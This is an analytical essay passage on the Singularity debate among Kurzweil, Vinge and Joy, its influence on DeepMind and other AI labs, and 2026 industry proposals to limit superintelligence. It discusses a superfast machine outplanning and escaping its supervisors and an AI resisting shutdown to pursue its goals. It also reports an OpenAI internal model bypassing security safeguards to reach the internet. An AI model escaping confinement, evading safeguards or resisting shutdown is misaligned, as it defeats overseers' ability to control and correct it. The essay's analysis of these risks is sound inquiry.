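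Kurzweil is also unclear about when the fifth epoch starts. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with it. In 2024 he writes that passing the Turing test will bring people into the fifth epoch, but he also identifies that epoch with brain–computer interfaces. A machine could pass the test years before anyone had a useful interface, so the epoch of the merger might begin before anyone had merged with a machine.

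In the sixth epoch, intelligence would rearrange ordinary matter into "computronium", which computes as much as physics allows. In his 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil expected civilisation to reach the computing limits of the solar system within this century and then expand outwards. He thought it could fill the universe within a couple of centuries if wormholes offered a way around the speed of light. Without such a shortcut, reaching the far side of our galaxy would take more than 70,000 years.

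### Intelligence that can grow

A human skull has room for about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and signals travel through the brain at only about 100 metres per second. Learning changes the connections but cannot add much capacity. If people join their brains to machines whose power keeps doubling, the machines must eventually do most of the thinking.

If machines start with 1% of a person's total computing capacity and their capacity doubles every sixteen months, they reach half of the total in about nine years and 99% in about eighteen. Starting from 0.01% would delay both by only about nine years. However, this calculation treats computing power as a measure of thinking, and a mind with 99% of its hardware outside the skull might still rely on the brain for its wishes and sense of who it is.

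Minds would also stop being separate in the way that people are. A machine can copy what it knows to other machines, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy that skill into someone else's mind. Kurzweil adds that a million machines could merge into one and then separate again. Vinge expects superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit a problem. Laws and customs are based on the idea that each body has one lasting mind. If a voter could temporarily become a thousand copies, election officials would have no rule for counting the votes.

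Kurzweil expects the distinction between human and machine to disappear, but he still calls the result human because he defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. Almost any successor that kept expanding would meet that definition, even one that shared no memories, feelings or values with people, so the definition cannot reassure anyone who worries about losing those things.

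Vinge sees a similar difficulty for an individual who lives indefinitely. He writes that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, but one that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

### Vinge's claim that our models will fail

In 1993 Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would create a world as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

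Even when people cannot foresee a better mind's ideas, knowing its goals can help them predict the outcome. Someone who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win, because they know it is built to win. But a machine that redesigns itself might change its goals, on purpose or by mistake, and then even this kind of prediction fails.

Speed would make errors harder to correct. Vinge imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people supervising it. If a committee spent a week investigating something the machine had done, the machine would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan its response. Vinge uses the example to argue that nobody could safely confine such a machine. Factories and experiments would not speed up a millionfold, but people might still notice a mistake only after it had led to many others.

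Vinge later made a more cautious claim in an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The economist Robin Hanson complained that this meant little more than expecting big changes once superhumans exist. The complaint is fair, but the weaker claim is much easier to defend than the 1993 version, which, taken literally, would require people to discard physics too.

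Hal Finney, a software developer, argued that people could predict at least a little about posthumans, even if, as is often said, posthumans will be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. A butterfly that flees from large animals predicts people well enough to avoid many of them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about much greater minds. But insects' instincts suit life among people because natural selection had countless generations to adjust them, and even those instincts offer no protection against a new insecticide. People would meet superhuman minds without any such adaptation.

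### Looking past the horizon

Kurzweil bases his case that we can foresee something of what lies beyond the singularity on a comparison with physicists who study black holes. In the epilogue to his 2005 book, online as *SingularityisNear Epilogue*, he asks how people whose brains manage 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second (cps) could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ cps will think and do in 2099. He answers that they can still have "meaningful insights" into it.

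Physicists can describe the inside of a black hole with general relativity, which they have tested extensively elsewhere. They also know roughly where the theory stops working, near the centre. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns at best predicts how much computing a civilisation will have, not what it will do with it. He gives a figure for the hardware of 2099 and, in the same sentence, asks how anyone could imagine its use.

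In the 2024 book, Kurzweil calls the coming transformation incomprehensible and writes, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity." Yet he has described that life in detail. In 2005, for example, he wrote that a romantic partner would be able to choose a virtual body for you that differs from the one you would choose yourself. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book in The New Republic, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

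These statements need not contradict one another, because some facts about a future civilisation are much easier to foresee than others.

| Kurzweil's prediction | What supports it | How superhuman minds could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence spreads no faster than light, unless there is a way around that limit | Well-tested physics | Only by discovering new physics |
| Machines do most of the thinking | Computing trends and the fixed size of the brain | By choosing to stop expanding |
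| People have more and more of their experiences in virtual reality | What people enjoy now | By changing what people enjoy |
| Superhuman minds serve people who remain unenhanced | A belief about the minds' motives | By wanting something else |

The last prediction matters most to ordinary people and has the weakest support. In 2001, Kurzweil called it "the likely outcome" that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to unenhanced people, whom they could satisfy with only a trivial part of their power. When he repeated the prediction in 2005, he dropped the word "likely". He expects these minds to respect their human origins. But descending from other animals has not made people serve apes. Vinge writes that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

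### Whether people stay in control

Kurzweil has made very different statements about control. In 2001 he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". In 2005 he wrote that we will "gain power over our fates". In 2024 he wrote that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

The two statements are partly compatible because "we" refers to different people in each. In 2001 Kurzweil was describing how progress would look to unenhanced people, and in 2024 he means people who are merging with AI. The later promise therefore depends on when that merging becomes possible. If brain implants arrive after human-level AI, as he now expects, unenhanced people will have to supervise the machines in the meantime.

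People can adapt to a change without being able to control it. An investor who understands a market crash perfectly still cannot stop it. Even if everyone became a million times more intelligent, competition among them could lead to results that none of them wanted.

Vinge worried that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. This is a serious challenge to Kurzweil's claim that people will not have to compete with AI because they will merge with it.

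### Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) drew the opposite conclusion from the same trends. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he took Kurzweil's forecast seriously and came to believe that computers could be powerful enough for them by 2030. He was sure that Kurzweil had understated the dangers.

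The passage that troubled Joy most describes people gradually becoming dependent on machines. Because machines make better decisions, people let them make more, until society becomes so complex that only machines can run it and switching them off would amount to suicide. This could happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Kurzweil had quoted the passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

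Joy worried mainly about self-replication, because an engineered germ or a nanobot could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons also took rare materials and closely guarded information, while a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. He wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He admitted that technologies with commercial uses would be much harder to inspect, and that people would lose some privacy.

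In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about what would become possible and how dangerous it could be. Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". But Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He argued that many projects contribute to it for different reasons, so there is no single programme to stop. He also argued that a ban would deprive sick people of treatments and drive research underground, where terrorists would have the expertise to themselves. Both there and in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he said that relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide".

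Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. For example, engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed that replicators should have to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil conceded that biology does not allow this safeguard. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

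The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large hidden programme, which supports Kurzweil's fear of secret research. But his narrower rules face the same problem, since anyone willing to break a ban would also ignore a guideline.

Computer viruses are a poor model for the danger Joy had in mind, because engineers improved their defences against them by learning from many attacks. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. They probably would, but they might have only one chance to stop a sufficiently deadly germ.

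Vinge had already argued that bans would fail, because automation offers such an advantage that any country forbidding it would only ensure that others got it first. He found this less comforting than Kurzweil did, because he thought human extinction was possible. He still believed people could influence how the transition begins, though it might not be clear which actions would help.

### Who would experience a break

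Kurzweil expects growth to continue smoothly through the Singularity, though in 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would appear to rupture history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". The black hole is a good comparison because its event horizon blocks only the view from outside. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon.

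The computer designer Danny Hillis gave Joy a similar answer when Joy asked about people merging with robots. He said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Mike Lorrey went further and argued that nobody will ever reach the singularity, because people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead.

Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a person, and he doubted that a person's identity would survive it. An embryo develops into a child gradually, but the difference is so large that calling the child an enhanced embryo would be misleading.

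The singularity would be the sharpest break for people who refused enhancement or could not afford it. Kurzweil expects enhancement to become affordable quickly. In 2005 he said that new technologies took about ten years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and he predicted that this would shorten to two or three years by 2025. But the gap can grow even as the wait shrinks, if capability grows faster. If capability doubles every year, people who are ten years behind have about a thousandth of what the leaders have. If it doubles every month, people who are only two years behind have less than a ten-millionth.

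### When, what and whether it is good

A forecaster may be confident about when the Singularity will come but unsure what it will bring or whether it will be good. Kurzweil, Vinge and Joy disagree mainly about the last two questions.

| Writer | When | What | Whether it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | About 2045 | People can foresee the outlines | Yes, if people manage the dangers |
| Vinge | Probably between 2005 and 2030, if at all | Mostly beyond human understanding | Present ideas of good and evil may not fit |
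| Joy | Powerful enough computers by 2030 | Much as Kurzweil describes, with greater dangers | Probably not, unless people give up some technologies |

Kurzweil's charts are mainly evidence about when a Singularity would happen. Joy could accept all of them and still want to stop the work leading to it. Vinge was more doubtful that a Singularity would happen than his 1993 dates suggest. When he ranked the possibilities in 1998, he put a very sudden takeoff first, but he put no Singularity at all second because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of software.

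The hardest question to settle may be whether the outcome is good. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argues that people cannot agree whether cars have been good for society even after decades of using them, so they cannot decide in advance which technologies to give up. His argument counts equally against Kurzweil's confidence that the Singularity can transform life "profoundly for the better".

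Vinge thinks that ideas of good and evil are based on separate, unchanging minds that can communicate only slowly, and such minds might no longer exist after the singularity. The people judging the result would also have changed. Someone who had merged with AI might be delighted, but the merger could have altered what delights them, so their approval would not show that they got what they had originally wanted.

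## How the idea spread and what it did to the AI field

Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy argued about the singularity in essays and books, but many of the people who built organisations around the idea first met on an email list. Some of them, or their readers, later founded AI laboratories, and others now warn against what those laboratories are building.

### From a mailing list to Google

In 1988 the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow started *Extropy*, a magazine about using technology to overcome human limits. Its readers called themselves Extropians and ran an email list from 1991. Finney, Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all wrote for the list. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later persuaded many technology executives that AI could be dangerous.

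Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he meant to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided that making one safe was the harder and more urgent problem. In 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel among its backers.

By 2009 the Summit was drawing speakers from Google and MIT, according to *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil (Kushner, 2009). Kurzweil was giving about 60 talks a year in person, for up to $30,000 each. A nanotechnology study for the US Congress had mentioned the Singularity, but only in stating that nanotechnology would matter whether or not one believed in it.

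In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, based at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It awards no degrees and mainly teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. It took over the Summits in 2012, and the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. Three years earlier, Peter Norvig, its director of research, had told Kushner of his "wait-and-see reaction" to some of Kurzweil's ideas about the future. The job gave Kurzweil standing in the industry, but there is little sign that it changed the direction of research. His team's work included automatic email replies, and he did not co-write the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.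 Kurzweil had a larger effect on AI through one of his readers.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his forecast for human-level AI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the idea that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

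Legg reasoned that abundant computing and data would make it more valuable to find algorithms that could use them. Better algorithms would then make computing and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to human-level AI. Large language models emerged in much this way. Legg used Kurzweil's trends but gave a better account of the software than Kurzweil, whose account relied on scanning the brain.

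The blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) contains the forecast. Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year, with an average of 2028 and a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. Kurzweil has never published a range like this. Legg also doubted that computing would keep growing double exponentially, and he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022.

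TIME reports that Legg took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, where he began a doctorate on machine intelligence in 2003. He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit about using neuroscience to build human-level AI. He also got himself invited to a party at Thiel's house, where he talked to Thiel about chess instead of his company. Business Insider reports that Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

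Legg's account is good evidence that Kurzweil's book shaped his forecast and career, but weaker evidence that the book changed when advanced AI arrived. Hassabis had his own reasons for starting DeepMind, and Legg told Patel that the company had perhaps "sped things up a bit", but that much of the same progress would have come before long anyway.

### The same forecast without the happy ending

Legg worried about the dangers from the beginning. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the researcher would work on safety only part-time because dropping his other work might have damaged his career.

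People who wrote about AI safety expected machines to surpass human beings, as Kurzweil did, but disagreed with him about what the machines would do next. Intelligence helps a machine achieve its goals but does not determine what those goals are. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once someone has switched the machine off. A very capable machine might therefore take resources that people need and resist attempts to stop it, even if it had no hostility towards people.

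In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden finds that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprisings of films and see the danger in this kind of indifference. When Kurzweil expects superhuman minds to respect their human origins, he assumes they will have a particular goal, and on this argument somebody would have to give them that goal.

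Safety writers still object to optimistic forecasts. When Altman predicted a gentle singularity in 2025, Zvi replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares went further in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who heard warnings about superhuman AI also learned that it might be possible. Although Yudkowsky had wanted to slow the arrival of human-level AI, Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed it up, partly by getting many people interested in it and partly by helping DeepMind find funding.

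### How academics received it

Most academics ignored or disliked the idea. Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook. In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg said that most researchers he knew who were trying to build human-level AI kept the term out of their papers because they feared colleagues would label them cranks.

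Some objections from that time have weakened because they assumed that programmers would have to write intelligence by hand, whereas developers now train networks that learn from data. The biologist Thomas Ray told Kushner that he saw no engineers at Microsoft programming intelligent software, since they were "struggling just to keep the operating system from collapsing". The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier said the Singularity would not happen "because software sucks". Norvig questioned whether anyone could upload a mind to a machine and whether the result would be conscious, and both questions are as open as they were then.

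Eden and his colleagues tried to get critics and supporters of the singularity to answer each other. They organised sessions on the subject at the European Conference for Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. They found that the two sides were often discussing different claims, so they invited both to write for a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and printed short rebuttals from known critics alongside the essays.

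Eden concludes from this work that every careful account of a mid-century singularity includes accelerating change, minds far beyond the human level, and a discontinuity that people cannot see past. He also distinguishes the scenario in which machines become superhuman by themselves, which most writers treat as a danger, from the one in which people enhance themselves, which most treat as a triumph. Journalists often confuse the two. Kurzweil mainly describes the second scenario, but his version fits Eden's definition awkwardly because only unenhanced people would experience a discontinuity.

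One of the book's contributors, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepted the predictions of accelerating change and superhuman minds but rejected the claim of a discontinuity. He measures a system's complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of it per second, and applies this measure to galaxies, animals and aircraft. By that measure, superhuman intelligence would be one more step in a long series, no more important than earlier ones. Chaisson's measure has a unit, which Kurzweil's "order" lacks, but energy flow is a poor guide to what a mind can do.

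Eden reports that nobody in the conference sessions thought people should ignore the risks of AI, which is unsurprising because researchers who considered the subject worthless were unlikely to submit a paper. Fisher and Severini hold universities partly responsible for the poor quality of the debate. Historians and social scientists were well placed to examine claims about centuries of technological change, but they often dismissed such questions, leaving technologists to argue among themselves.

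### The charge of religion

Lanier called the Singularity "a new religion" with a Messiah and an end of the world, and said that fanatics always expect the end in their own lifetime. Others mock it as the "rapture of the nerds".

Kurzweil's singularity resembles a religion. He promises a life without death to those who survive until the technology is ready, and when Kushner met him he was taking 150 pills a day to live that long. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. He keeps fifty boxes of his late father's belongings and plans to use technology to bring his father back to life. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a photograph of Kurzweil holding a sandwich board like a street preacher's.

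Kurzweil's philosophy of history provides better evidence for the charge. In the last of his six epochs, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence saturates its matter. When a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini point out that he has called the Singularity our "destiny" and described the spread of order as the meaning and purpose of technological change. They also note the parallel with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was carrying the world towards a final union of minds.

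Kurzweil replies more seriously in the 2005 book, where he admits the similarities but says he did not arrive at his views by looking for a substitute faith. He began studying trends to work out which technologies would be available by the time he finished an invention.

His reply is fair about the trends. Computing became cheaper regardless of what Kurzweil hoped, and a forecast can be correct even if the forecaster badly wants it to be true. As Eden complained, calling the idea a religion also gives critics an excuse not to examine the evidence. But price trends can't show that the universe has a purpose. That claim matters to the argument because it makes every obstacle look temporary. If intelligence is the purpose of evolution, a war, a ban or a failed technology can only delay the outcome. Without that purpose, the later epochs will happen only if somebody has the means and the desire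 to bring them about.

### How a curve turns choices into destiny

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI are mostly about history rather than technology. To be confident that AI will soon transform society, a person has to believe that machines can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past still hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Knowing how today's systems work settles none of these questions.

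A trend line can hide how much it depends on people's decisions. Each point on a chart of computing prices exists because companies built factories and customers bought chips, but the chart shows only the resulting prices. Anyone who extends the line is assuming that people will keep making similar choices. The forecast of infinite population went wrong this way when families chose to have fewer children.

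Fisher and Severini find the same habit in authors who avoid Kurzweil's cosmic language. In a 2021 essay, Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming changes unstoppable. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) sometimes explains progress by costs and incentives, but at other times treats technology as a force with a will of its own. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, so many of them probably already took the prospect seriously.

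Critics of Kurzweil can also go wrong by extrapolating from a curve. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

In discussing bans on automation, Vinge argued that competition can make an outcome very likely even if nobody chooses it. This is the best answer to Fisher and Severini, who largely agree that competition exerts this pressure. But competition depends on what the competitors believe and the rules they must follow, and people can change both.

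In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject inevitability more completely. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting businesses to adopt them, and expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. That would give institutions time to shape each stage. Weak productivity growth fits this view so far. The view is less useful for understanding AI research itself, where the companies that invent new methods can adopt them the same day.

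### Whether forecasts fulfil themselves

Moore's law is the standard example of a technological forecast that helped make itself true, and Moore himself came to describe it that way. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published shared roadmaps of what the next generation would require and when. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to double the density of their chips in two years also had to match them or lose customers.

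A shared forecast can bring money and people to a problem, which helps explain why companies were willing to increase their research effort 18-fold to stay on schedule. It doesn't guarantee that they will find a solution, though. Intel had expected to raise the clock speed of its Pentium 4 design to 10 gigahertz, but overheating kept it below 4.

The idea has influenced the AI field partly through rivalry between labs. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly to keep Google, which by then owned DeepMind, from controlling human-level AI. Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* describes the result ten years later. Lab leaders had grave doubts about safety, but all were convinced that others would press ahead if they paused, and that whoever got there first would get most of the benefits.

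Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. In a simple example, two laboratories each decide whether to pause or race, and the table gives the value of each choice to one of them.

| What the other laboratory does | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Races | 0 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other laboratory pauses, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. Each laboratory will therefore do what it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that both pause. But if racing against a rival that has paused is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. Changing expectations would then have no effect, and only a penalty for racing could lead the laboratories to pause.

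Belief alone does not explain why AI arrived. Many people also believed in Kurzweil's nanobots and the defeat of ageing, and those are far behind his schedule. Belief seems to speed up a technology most when there is already a method that improves with more money, as neural networks do with more computing.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Von Foerster published his doomsday date partly to persuade people to prevent it, and a forecast of runaway AI might likewise lead people to slow AI down.

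### What laboratory leaders say now

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about the claim on social media. Kurzweil and Vinge use the event horizon to mean a limit on what people can foresee, whereas Altman uses it to mean a point of no return and goes on to predict what lies beyond it.

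Other leaders have dated the singularity differently. Musk has said that we have already entered it, according to *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026). Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", and he told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in" (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). These remarks don't define the term in a way that would let anyone check whether the singularity has begun. The term also helps to sell products, as when Hassabis used it to end more than two hours of announcements.

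In 2026 the same people began to talk differently about the pace of progress. In July, Hassabis repeated his line about the foothills and proposed an American standards body (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). Companies would at first volunteer their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards could not keep up. In 2023 he had seen little sense in such proposals because models were too weak to be dangerous by themselves. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him.

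On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making its successors more capable. These steps are small, because they apply to only one company and six weeks is about a third of the time it has taken, since 2023, for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double.

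Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles, that the industry should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

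Altman called progress unstoppable, but five years later he says that society will soon have to choose how far AI may surpass people, according to a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. This treats the pace as a choice but keeps part of Kurzweil's plan, because the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If people could enhance their own minds, they could safely allow more powerful machines. Brain implants are progressing slowly, so any early increase in the limits would have to depend on better safety methods.

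OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to access the internet. It complains that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and did not know whether they followed similar standards. A sceptic could answer that leading companies gain from rules that hold back their rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen had already accused AI executives in 2023 of seeking a government-protected cartel.

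The limits would also need a measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

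The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. A reliable way for laboratories to check on one another might be enough if each prefers a joint pause, as in the table. But if any laboratory would gain more by racing while the rest held back, the agreement would need penalties, which companies cannot easily impose on one another.
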